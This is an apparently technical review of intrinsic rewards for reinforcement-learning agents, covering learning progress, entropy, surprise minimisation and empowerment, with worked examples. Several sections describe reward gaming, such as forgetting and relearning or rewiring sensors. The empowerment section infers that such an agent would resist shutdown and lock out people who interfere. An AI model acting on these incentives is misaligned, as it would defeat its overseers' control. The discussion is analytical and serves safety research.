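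An ideal Bayesian learner avoids this because it adjusts less as evidence accumulates. Linke, Ady and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (2019). They compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a setting with a single state, where each action supplied data to a separate learner. Some of the learners' targets were easy to predict, some were pure noise and some drifted over time. Simple rewards for the amount of learning, such as the change in a learner's weights, worked most reliably when the learners were "introspective", meaning they learned faster when progress was possible and slower when it was not.

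Progress can also be measured on later observations. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* studies this with an in-context learner, a sequence model that adapts its predictions to the data in its input without changing its weights. The reward compares how well the model predicts the rest of the agent's history with and without one observation. This avoids retraining but introduces a new bias. If a machine tosses a fair coin and displays each result for two steps, seeing the first display makes the second fully predictable, so the agent earns 1 bit per toss even if it already knows exactly how the machine works.

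The paper proves that no reward computed from a finite number of such a model's predictions can match expected information gain in every environment where the next state depends on the current one. It also proves that a suitable reward approaches information gain over long histories when each result depends only on the chosen action and the unknown facts, as in a series of separate experiments.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

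Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compare errors across successive versions of the model. They define the noisy-television problem by splitting the next observation into two parts:

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

The observation has two parts: one determined by the new state and the action, and ε, which is unlearnable noise independent of the dynamics. As ε grows, it dominates the observation and any reward based on novelty or prediction error. The noise may already be present in a place, or an action may trigger it. This definition covers random pixels laid over a view, but not the sticky actions in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because their randomness is part of the dynamics.

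Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, works as follows:

1. A dynamics model predicts the next observation. Its error e is the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. The agent stores the transition in a replay buffer, its record of past experience, and stores the error in a short queue.
3. A second network, the error model, trains on the queue to predict what error the previous version of the dynamics model would make in a given situation.
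4. The agent receives r_int = (predicted old error) − (e under the current model). The reward is zero until the queue is full.
5. Both networks update at regular intervals.

If the mean squared error for the lamp falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the agent earns a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. For a coin that the model already predicts as well as possible, the old and new errors are equal on average and the reward averages zero, though individual tosses may still give positive or negative rewards.

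Hou and colleagues claim that this reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their theorem shows only that the reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant, and that one is zero exactly when the other is, given some conditions. This lower bound does not guarantee that a larger reward means a larger gain. With a constant of 1, the theorem allows a reward of 2 for a gain of 0.1 and a reward of 1.1 for a gain of 1, so an agent could prefer the place where it learns less. The theorem also averages the old error over all the models the agent considered possible, whereas the algorithm averages the recorded errors of one model.

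The experiments are stronger evidence. In the handwritten-digit test that Mavor-Parker and colleagues had used, the rewards for predictable and random pairs both reached zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent took about 400 steps and treated the two kinds of pair differently until then.

The next test was a 3D maze with 2,176 reachable states. The new agent covered the most states in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 over ten runs with a wall of random pixels and 1,340 with an action that replaced its view with a random photograph. Without noise, the best agent was one rewarded for distance from the states it had already visited in the episode, which covered 1,276 states. The new agent covered about 1,269 without noise, inferred from its average of 1,347.6 across the three conditions.

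*Mountain Car*, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, shows the trade-off more clearly. The researchers divided its states into 100 bins and added an action that froze the car and returned random observations. Coverage is averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
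| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in action-based features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage when noise was added, but without noise, four of its six rivals, including two not shown, covered more states. With noise, its lead over the ensemble was small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points for Learning Progress Monitoring.

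On Atari games, the method did best in four of six comparisons. Random photographs lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and left it almost unchanged in *Ms. Pac-Man*. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it earned a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million. As a reward for learning should, its intrinsic reward fell as the agent exhausted one area and rose sharply when the agent reached a new one.

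### Estimating the noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a broader goal, the total improvement on everything the agent has visited. If they add up these improvements over training without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel. Each visit then contributes the model's error at that moment minus its error on the same transition at the end of training. The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it:

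r_int = current error − critic's estimate of the final error

The critic trains on the error that remains after each update. It only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict, which should be easier than predicting the transition itself. If it underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent returns there for the reward and collects data that correct the estimate.

Bhaskara and Wang tested this on a 30 × 30 grid. Each square in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, while squares in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs:

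| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Critic that knows the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Learned critic | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation on position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Exact visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation on pixels | 6.84 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |

The one-step progress reward did worse than no reward. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in measuring progress from a single sample. The coin arithmetic above suggests another cause, since an update can reduce the error on a random pattern that will never appear again. Random movement is a strong baseline here because the grid has no walls. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method in a larger environment.

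*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) rewards learnable novelty and subtracts a penalty for noise, but it reduces or removes the penalty if the agent would soon reach states with much left to learn. This should stop a noisy corridor from deterring an agent that could find an unexplored room at the other end.

### Forgetting and relearning

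An agent rewarded each time it learns something could collect more reward by forgetting what it knows and learning it again. Suppose its model's error on a room falls from 1.0 to 0.2, so the agent earns 0.8. While the agent is elsewhere, the model forgets the room and the error returns to 1.0. Relearning the room then earns the agent another 0.8 each cycle, unless it also loses 0.8 when the error rises, in which case relearning only restores its earlier total.

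Measuring progress on a fixed test set, and counting losses as well as gains, can prevent an agent from earning extra reward by forgetting and relearning. Without discounting, the rewards then add up to the first error minus the last, regardless of what happens in between. Setting negative rewards to zero removes this protection. So does measuring progress only where the agent currently is, because it then gets no negative reward for what it forgets elsewhere. Learning Progress Monitoring and Curiosity-Critic both measure errors on the agent's current experience. Under Curiosity-Critic, a forgotten room would have an error above the critic's estimate, so the agent could earn a reward for it again.

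Researchers have observed the forgetting, though mostly with prediction-error rewards. *Never Forget* (2019) attributes a sharp drop in a curious agent's VizDoom performance after 10 million steps to forgetting. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) suggests that the problem usually goes unnoticed because each episode returns the agent to the same starting point. It proposes separate curiosity modules for different parts of the environment.

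Keeping old experience can also help prevent forgetting. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), the model of an exploring agent called Plan2Explore showed no sign of forgetting an object after it was removed from the environment. Clearing the agent's replay buffer as well made the error rise dramatically. None of these experiments shows an agent that learned to forget because relearning earned reward. That exploit follows from how the reward is calculated, but it remains theoretical.

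### Endless facts and weak models

A reward for learning can also trap an agent with facts that are learnable but useless. An endless library of books filled with random digits would do this. Unlike the noise on a television, the digits on a page stay the same each time the agent returns, so it can learn them. Each new digit provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information gain. The agent could keep reading forever, because information gain is limited only by how much there is to know, and the formula gives no extra weight to facts that matter for a task.

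Learning Progress Monitoring could have a similar problem even with a single fact. It uses the logarithm of the error, so halving an error of 0.0004 gives the same reward as halving an error of 0.4. A model that kept halving its error would keep getting the same reward for ever smaller improvements. In the digit test, the rewards faded to zero, so this may rarely happen in practice.

No one has demonstrated an agent caught in either trap. Linke and colleagues come closest, with targets that keep drifting so that learning never ends, but the designer wants the agent to follow those targets. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), which proposes another measure of learning progress, includes an image task that a model essentially has to memorise, but the task is finite, so it can't test whether an agent would go on memorising forever.

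The opposite problem arises when the model is too weak to learn something important. Suppose a door opens according to a pattern that spans fifty steps, but the agent's model remembers only one. The error stays high, so the agent earns nothing for studying the door and goes elsewhere. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that their critic would treat such error as part of the noise floor, but they consider this an efficient use of a limited model because it directs the agent toward things the model can learn. They don't test this argument, and it holds only if the designer can do without whatever the model can't learn. A raw prediction-error reward would keep the agent at the door, but it would also keep the agent at a noisy television, because the error stays high in both cases.

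## Rewards for varied activity

Rewards for surprise and for learning depend on how well the agent's model predicts, so they change as the model improves. An entropy reward depends only on how widely the agent's activity is spread, so the agent can keep earning it even with nothing left to learn.

### Entropy of the visited states

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, consider an agent with no task and look for a policy that visits all states as evenly as possible. Let d(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The quantity to maximise is

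H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s)

An agent that never leaves one state scores 0, and one that divides its time evenly among n states scores log₂ n.

This is not an ordinary reward, because the value of visiting a state depends on how often the agent visits all the others. Hazan and colleagues replace it with a series of ordinary rewards:

1. Estimate how often the agent's current mixture of policies visits each state.
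2. Give each state a reward that is higher the rarer its visits, roughly −log d(s).
3. Find a policy that does well on this reward.
4. Add that policy to the mixture with a small weight, and repeat.

They prove that the mixture comes within any chosen distance ε of the highest possible entropy if steps 1 and 3 are accurate enough. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of states and to 1/ε².

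The agent draws one policy from the mixture at the start of each run and follows it throughout, so the variety can lie between runs instead of within them. An agent that sits in one state on half its runs and in another state on the rest scores 1 bit, the same as an agent that keeps moving between the two.

A high score also doesn't guarantee full coverage. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) points out that entropy can stay high while the probability of visiting some state falls toward zero. If an agent visits 99 of 100 states equally often and never visits the last, its entropy is only 0.014 bits below the maximum of 6.64. The missed state could still hold the only thing a later task needs.

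Randomness in the environment is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent can enter either a corridor of six cells or a room that moves it at random among eight states. If it spends equal time in each cell of the corridor, it scores log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If it takes no action in the room, it scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An agent that has to choose one of them permanently therefore gets the highest score by choosing the room and doing nothing.

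If the agent can move freely between the corridor and the room, the best policy covers all 14 states evenly and scores 3.81 bits, but it spends 57% of its time in the room. If a screen that shows a million different pictures replaces the room, the corridor's share of the time falls below 0.001%. A count bonus for the room's eight states would shrink with repeated visits, whereas the entropy reward stays at its full value.

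### Varied actions and paths

A designer can instead reward the entropy of the agent's own choices:

H(A | s) = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Many algorithms add this term to a task reward to aid learning. An agent that maximised it alone, one step at a time, would act at random.

The maximum occupancy principle extends this reward over the agent's whole future. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that animals eat in order to keep moving, instead of moving in order to eat. Their agent has no task reward and maximises the expected value of

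Σ γᵗ [α·H(A | sₜ) + w·H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first term is the entropy of the agent's actions. The second is the entropy of the next state S′ given the action, or the randomness the environment adds. The weights α and w set the balance between the two terms. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that entropy is the only smooth measure that gives more credit to less probable paths and adds up consistently from step to step.

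An agent of this kind avoids dying, although nothing in the formula mentions death. A dead agent has only one option forever, so its future entropy is zero. With α = 1 and w = 0, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(γV), where V is the value in bits of the state it leads to. Suppose an agent at the edge of a cliff can step off or step back to a place where it will always have two safe actions. The safe place is worth 1/(1 − γ) bits:

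- With γ = 0.9, it is worth 10 bits. The odds in favour of stepping back are 2⁹ to 1, so the agent steps off about once in 513 times.
- With γ = 0.5, it is worth 2 bits. The odds are only 2 to 1, so the agent steps off one time in three.

The agent is therefore cautious because it values the distant future. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) likewise attributes the seemingly goal-directed behaviour of such agents to long-term occupancy, which keeps them from maximising entropy at every step. Caution also depends on death ending the agent's choices. If dying returned it to the start of a game with all its actions available, it would have much less reason to stay alive.

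Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a grid of four rooms, each with a food source. The agent lost one unit of energy per step and died at zero. With w = 0, it roamed through all four rooms and headed almost straight for food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for eating stayed near one food source, while one that moved at random died before it had visited much of the grid.

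In a task with a pole hinged to a cart, the agent swung the pole from side to side without letting it fall, whereas an agent rewarded for surviving kept it nearly upright. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin with no reward except the entropy of its actions, in episodes that ended if it fell over.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the maximum occupancy principle to an agent that can't see whether food is present until it reaches the food source. The agent explored a 5 × 5 grid extensively and often switched between its two food sources. However, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the value of every zero-energy state to zero, as the principle requires, so the designer still decides which states count as terminal.

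A positive weight w brings back the noisy-television problem. With w = 1, the agent receives 3 bits per step for next-state entropy in the random room and none in the corridor, where each move has a known result. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms move the agent at random, agents with a larger w spent more time there. Agents with a higher γ spent less, because they couldn't reliably get food from inside it. If the noisy room had kept the agent fed, a long-sighted agent would have had no reason to leave. On the cart, noise in one half of the track also attracted agents with a positive w, and in some settings it shortened their lives significantly.

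In another of their experiments, the agent had a pet that moved at random and a lever that opened or closed the pet's fence. With w = 0, the fence was open about half the time. With w = 1, the agent left it open almost all the time, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as a basic form of altruism. But the pet's random movement is also a source of noise, and opening the fence increases it. The same formula would lead an agent to release anything that moved unpredictably, whether or not being released benefited it.

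Setting w to zero removes the direct reward for noise, but an agent can still collect reward from useless actions. Pressing buttons at random on a panel of 16 disconnected buttons gives it 4 bits per step, twice as much as walking at random in four directions. No one has reported an agent doing this, but it follows from the formula. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues discuss a variant that subtracts the logarithm of the number of available actions, which removes the panel's advantage. With w = 0, though, an agent could then never receive more than 0 per step, and since a dead agent also receives 0, it would have no incentive to survive.

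### Low surprise and the dark room

Some researchers argue for the opposite reward. The free-energy principle, a theory of the brain developed mainly by Karl Friston, holds that living things stay alive by keeping surprise low. One objection is that an animal could keep surprise low by finding a dark, quiet room and staying there.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a debate about this objection. Thornton argues that if surprise depends only on how often different sensations occur, the best strategy is to shut them out. Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model m, so the quantity to minimise is H(s | m), not H(s). An animal that expects a lively world will find a dark room very surprising, while some cave-dwelling animals expect the dark and stay there.

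Suppose an agent expects darkness a tenth of the time. In a dark room, its sensations have no entropy, but each dark moment carries 3.3 bits of surprise. In a place that is dark as often as it expects, the average surprise is only 0.47 bits, so the agent should leave the room to reduce its surprise. It keeps this reason to leave only if its expectation stays fixed. If it learns as though it had already seen ten moments, one of them dark, then ninety more dark moments raise its probability for darkness to 0.91. The surprise of each dark moment falls to 0.14 bits, and the agent no longer has a reason to leave.

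Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, doubt that hunger would drive such an agent out of a dark room, because it can predict its growing hunger perfectly well. They also object to the explanation that it leaves because it predicts that it won't stay in dark rooms. Either people don't make such predictions, or a theory that allows them can explain any behaviour. Assuming that the predictions can't be revised doesn't obviously help, since people on hunger strike stop expecting to eat.

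One of two replies, *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020), argues that an agent minimising surprise over a long future must first learn about the world. Its formula for expected free energy includes a reward for information gain, which should lead the agent outside. But once the agent knows its surroundings, it has no more information to gain, so the argument better explains why the agent would explore than why it would never return.

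In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) hold that animals have deeply rooted, optimistic expectations, such as that their blood sugar will be adequate even during a famine, and act to make them true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, which also defends the free-energy approach, objects that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be "optimistic" in the same sense.

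The optimistic reply has a drawback for designers of artificial agents, because choosing fixed expectations to keep an agent out of the dark room is much like writing an extrinsic reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove a version of this for deterministic environments with discounting, where their agent that minimises expected free energy is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 in every state where it is alive and 0 in every state where it is not.

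### Surprise-minimising agents

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built an agent that learns its expectations as it goes. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a model p of the states it has visited during the current episode, and its reward for reaching a state s is

r_int = log p(s)

The agent then updates p with the new state. Its policy also receives the current settings of p, so it can plan for how its actions will change its expectations. In the six-cell corridor, visiting every cell equally often gives a reward of about −2.58 bits per step once the model has settled. Standing still raises the reward to 0, the highest possible value, so the dark-room objection applies fully to this agent.

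It doesn't apply where the environment changes by itself. In *Tetris*, new blocks keep arriving and fill the board unless the player clears them. Without any task reward, the SMiRL agent learned to play almost perfectly, with no deaths, and matched an agent trained on the task reward. Two novelty-seeking agents built ever more varied piles of blocks instead of clearing them. In the shooting game *Doom*, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained with SMiRL learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while the novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off.

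Berseth and colleagues also measured how unruly each environment was by comparing the entropy of the states an agent visited with the entropy under random play. In *Tetris*, a novelty-seeking agent raised the entropy by only 1.5, while SMiRL lowered it by 11.9, giving a combined score of −10.4. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, the changes were +17.2 and −2.9, giving a score of +14.3. A strongly negative score means that disorder arises without the agent's help and that the agent can reduce it. Most Atari games do not have strongly negative scores, so Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on them.

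Even in a suitable environment, the agent may need to explore before it can find safety. In a haunted house where enemies chased the agent, SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the safe room. With an added bonus based on visit counts, the agent learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early on but much less later.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a simple learning rule to choose whether the agent seeks or avoids surprise in each episode. The rule favours the objective that lets the agent change its level of surprise more, which could still favour idleness. Over a long episode in the corridor, a random walker already visits the six cells about equally, so seeking surprise can add almost no entropy, while standing still removes all 2.58 bits of it.

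### Rewards on a network's own firing

All these rewards depend on the agent's actions or the states it encounters. A designer could also base a reward on the activity of the neural network that controls the agent, for instance by rewarding the agent when a target share of the network's units fire. Researchers have barely tested this idea.

*Giving Up Control Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ott, 2020) treats each unit as a separate agent that chooses whether to fire. Besides a shared task reward, each unit receives rewards for firing, for keeping the number of active units near a target, and for firing just before the units it connects to. Ott notes that these rewards have an "obvious attractor", in which the same group of units always fires. He therefore penalizes units that are always active or always silent.

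Ott tested the scheme on one task, balancing a pole on a cart. The table gives the average number of attempts needed to reach a set score, over ten repetitions:

| Reward | 1 layer | 2 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 7,691 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Task and internal rewards | 1,480 | 1,910 | 4,824 |
| Internal rewards for 1,000 attempts, then both | 1,275 | 3,718 | 4,419 |

The deeper networks trained with the task reward alone had not reached the score when training stopped at 20,000 attempts. The internal rewards clearly helped, but Ott calls the results "very preliminary". Every network in the comparison also received the task reward, either from the start or after the first 1,000 attempts, so the results don't show what a network would do with internal rewards alone.

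A network could probably earn rewards for varied activity without doing anything useful. If the target is ten active units out of 100, the same ten could always fire, which meets the target exactly whatever the inputs are. Ott's penalty rules this out, but ten groups of ten units could fire in rotation. Ten units would then always be active, no unit would be always active or always silent, and each group's firing would predict the next. The pattern would also have log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of entropy.

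This exploit is hypothetical, but it depends less on the environment than any of the others. An agent rewarded for the entropy of the states it visits must at least find a room that moves it about. A network controls its own firing directly, so it can produce whatever pattern is rewarded while ignoring its inputs and leaving its outputs unused. A reward for integrated information (Φ) also depends only on the network, though it measures how the units affect one another instead of how much they fire. In Ott's networks, only the task reward depended on what happened to the pole.

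## Empowerment, the reward for control

An entropy reward can count variety that the agent did nothing to cause, such as being moved at random around a room. Empowerment counts only what the agent could bring about through its own actions and then observe. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it as a channel capacity, the term in communication theory for the most information a channel can carry. The agent's actions are the message, and its later observation is what arrives at the other end:

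E(s) = max I(a₁…aₙ; oₙ | s), over all distributions of a₁…aₙ

The agent starts in state s, takes n actions, and then observes oₙ. The mutual information depends on the probability of each action sequence, so the definition uses the distribution over sequences that maximizes it.

Because of this maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. If an agent always walks left, its actions never vary, so they have no mutual information with its position. Its empowerment is unaffected, because it could have gone elsewhere. Empowerment is therefore a property of a state, and an agent rewarded for it seeks states that offer many options but doesn't have to use any of them.

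When every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce. Klyubin and colleagues use a grid on which the agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and can always see its position. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Their grid has no edges, but the same count works in a corner, where two of the moves hit a wall and have the same result as staying:

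| Steps | In the open | In a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| 2 | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits | log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits |

Empowerment is lower when actions have uncertain results. A lamp that always follows its switch gives 1 bit, but one that does the opposite one time in ten gives only 0.53 bits. A room that moves the agent at random gives none, because the agent's actions don't affect where it ends up. A television that changes channel by itself also gives none. If a button switches the television to a random channel, as in Burda and colleagues' maze, the agent gets at most 1 bit, because it can choose only whether to press the button.

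### Computing the capacity

The standard method for finding the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every sequence of actions the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is on average, and measure how far each sequence's outcomes diverge from this average, in bits (D).
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2^D, rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeat from step 2.

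In the corner, with one step, three of the agent's five actions leave it in place. If all five are equally likely, it stays put 60% of the time and the mutual information is only 1.37 bits. Step 3 raises the probability of each of the two actions that move the agent from 1/5 to 1/3 and lowers the other three to 1/9 each, which gives the full 1.58 bits.

The algorithm can get as close to the exact answer as the designer likes, but it has to go through every sequence, and five actions make 9.8 million sequences of ten steps. It also needs to know the probability of every outcome. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both requirements by training a neural network, the decoder q, to guess which actions took the agent from state s to state s′. Their estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information:

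I ≥ H(a) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′)

Suppose each of 16 buttons turns a panel a different colour, and the agent presses them equally often. The entropy of its actions is 4 bits. An untrained decoder gives each button a probability of 1/16, so the estimate is 4 − 4 = 0 bits. Once the decoder has learned which colour goes with which button, it is always right, and the estimate rises to 4 bits.

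The bound is exact only when the decoder's probabilities are correct, and is otherwise too low. An agent may therefore overlook a place where it has a lot of control because its decoder hasn't yet learned what its actions do there. Another network learns to estimate empowerment by matching an expression derived from the decoder, and its estimate can be too high or too low. Mohamed and Rezende report that the resulting behaviour matched the behaviour produced by computing empowerment exactly.

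In *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018) save computation by skipping the search for the best distribution. They assume that the agent chooses its actions uniformly, which in the corner would give only 1.37 bits. They also measure the variety of outcomes by their average distance from the mean outcome, so two outcomes that are far apart can score higher than a dozen that are close together. They expect the fixed distribution to matter most where the environment is random and some actions have less certain outcomes than others.

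For machines that move continuously, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, derive a formula from the machine's equations of motion. They assume that the agent's actions are weak, that the effects of actions are proportional to their size, and that the noise is Gaussian. The capacity, in bits, is then the largest value of

½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢσᵢ)

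Here ρᵢ measures how strongly the future state responds to actions of type i, and σᵢ is how much of a fixed total effort the agent puts into them. With only one type of action, a product ρσ of 3 gives 1 bit and a product of 15 gives 2 bits. The formula is much faster than enumeration. Its assumptions fail when the agent can push hard, and probably also when the agent hits something, because its motion then changes abruptly.

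Except for Magrans de Abril and Kanai's one-step reward, all these methods score action sequences that the agent fixes in advance. They leave out any control it could gain by reacting to what happens along the way, such as correcting its course after a gust of wind.

### Balancing, staying central and staying alive

Tiomkin and colleagues' formula explains the well-known tendency of empowered agents to balance things. When a pendulum stands almost upright, a slight push decides which way it will fall, so its future depends heavily on what the agent does. A hanging pendulum responds much less. Their controller balanced an inverted pendulum with no reward for doing so. It always takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment at the next step, so it can get stuck in a state that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

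Agents that maximise empowerment also favour central places, following a principle that Klyubin and colleagues sum up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They computed the ten-step empowerment of every cell in a 10 × 10 maze. It ranged from 4.50 bits to 6.41 bits, and at the maximum an agent can reach about 85 of the 100 cells. The cells with the highest empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze.

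The same principle leads an agent to avoid death. Once a predator has eaten the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. As with the maximum occupancy principle, this protection depends on death ending the agent's choices. It also depends on the horizon, because an agent that looks five steps ahead sees no loss of options in a tunnel that leads to certain death ten steps later. The agent could learn to avoid the tunnel if it added up its empowerment over its whole future, but a controller that only moves toward higher empowerment could enter it.

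### Control over things that don't matter

The panel with 16 colours shows the main weakness of this reward. An agent standing in front of it has 4 bits of empowerment from the panel alone, while one step on the open grid gives 2.32 bits. The colours affect nothing else, but the agent can collect the full reward by standing next to the panel forever. It doesn't have to press a button, because empowerment depends on what it could do. The disconnected buttons that an entropy reward would favour produce no empowerment, but they would if each were connected to its own light.

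No one has reported an agent caught in this way, but Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced empowerment, recognised the possibility. Their companion paper *Empowerment* considers a species that evolves in total darkness under selection for empowerment. If light never reaches its eyes, and maintaining eyes uses resources, selection removes them. If the animal can produce a flash that it sees, selection preserves both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

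A longer horizon can help. Suppose the agent has to choose permanently between an open floor and a booth containing only the panel. Its empowerment, in bits, depends on how far ahead it looks and on whether the panel shows only the latest colour or a record of every colour chosen:

| Steps ahead | Open floor | Panel with latest colour | Panel with full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 4 | 4 |
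| 2 | 3.70 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 7.79 | 4 | 40 |

When it looks at least three steps ahead, the agent prefers the open floor to the simple panel. But a panel with 1,000 colours would keep the agent in the booth until it looked 22 steps ahead. If the panel keeps a record, as a notepad does, a longer horizon makes the problem worse, because the panel's value grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the floor's grows only with the logarithm of the area within reach.

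Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their grid and computed five-step empowerment, which is 5.93 bits on an empty grid. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each position of the box counts as a separate outcome. If it can push the box but can't see it, the box adds nothing. An immovable box lowers the value slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst, because it blocks some paths. A designer who wants the agent to look for useful control therefore has to choose observations that include useful outcomes and leave out trivial ones. That requires some of the task knowledge that an intrinsic reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

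In their companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues say that an agent can increase its empowerment either by going where empowerment is high or by changing its own sensors and actuators. They studied the second method as a model of evolution, but in a learning agent it would be a way to cheat. If the agent could connect its actions directly to its sensors, so that its observations showed everything it had just done, it would reach maximum empowerment without affecting anything outside itself.

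### Empowerment as a motive for power

Empowerment looks too easy to satisfy in the panel, but another worry is that an agent could satisfy it by taking power over people. Klyubin and colleagues motivate the measure with chimpanzees, whose high status gives them mating choices, and people, whose money gives them options. They suggest that someone who doesn't know what to do should choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". They mean this as an intuition about why the measure is useful, but it would be an alarming rule for a highly capable machine.

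Many agents might seek power even without a reward for it, as a means to something else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Alexander Turner and others suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. With other rewards, an agent that has enough resources for its goal may have no use for more. An agent rewarded for empowerment has no such stopping point, because power is itself the goal, although each further bit of empowerment requires twice as many options.

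Two incentives follow from the definition. An agent has no empowerment once it is switched off, so it has the same reason to resist being switched off as to avoid a predator. It also has a reason to keep people from interfering. If the agent controls a lamp but a person reverses its choice one time in ten, the agent has 0.53 bits of control over the lamp. Locking the person out of the room raises this to 1 bit.

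These incentives are inferred from the formula, and the agents described above were far too limited to test them. How serious they are also depends on what counts as power. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, distinguishes empowerment from Turner and colleagues' notion of power, the ability to obtain reward under many possible objectives. The agent in front of the coloured panel has high empowerment but little power in Turner's sense, unless some of those objectives concern colours. With a short horizon, it might never look for more, but an agent that valued its empowerment over many years would have a reason to protect the panel, its electricity supply and itself.

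### Empowering a person instead

One response to this worry is to reward an agent for someone else's empowerment. An assistant that increases a person's control over future outcomes could be useful without knowing what the person wants. A 2020 method by Du and colleagues estimated a user's empowerment by simulating random behaviour. More recent work mostly uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour rather than the maximum over possible behaviours. It is easier to compute, but it no longer measures what the person could do. A person who always leaves a lamp on has no effective empowerment over it, even though they could turn it off.

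Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. When the next piece of code is predictable, writing it gives the programmer little influence over the final program. They therefore train the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make:

1. Take a program from a collection and cut it off at a random point.
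2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of the code that follows, for every possible length of completion.
3. Choose the longest completion whose probability is above a threshold, and train the assistant to produce it.

In a double-blind study, 18 people tried this assistant and an untrained one limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They preferred the empowering assistant 78% of the time. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and they deleted fewer characters from the empowering assistant's suggestions after accepting them. In a separate test where a language model replaced the programmer, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant trained on ordinary completions.

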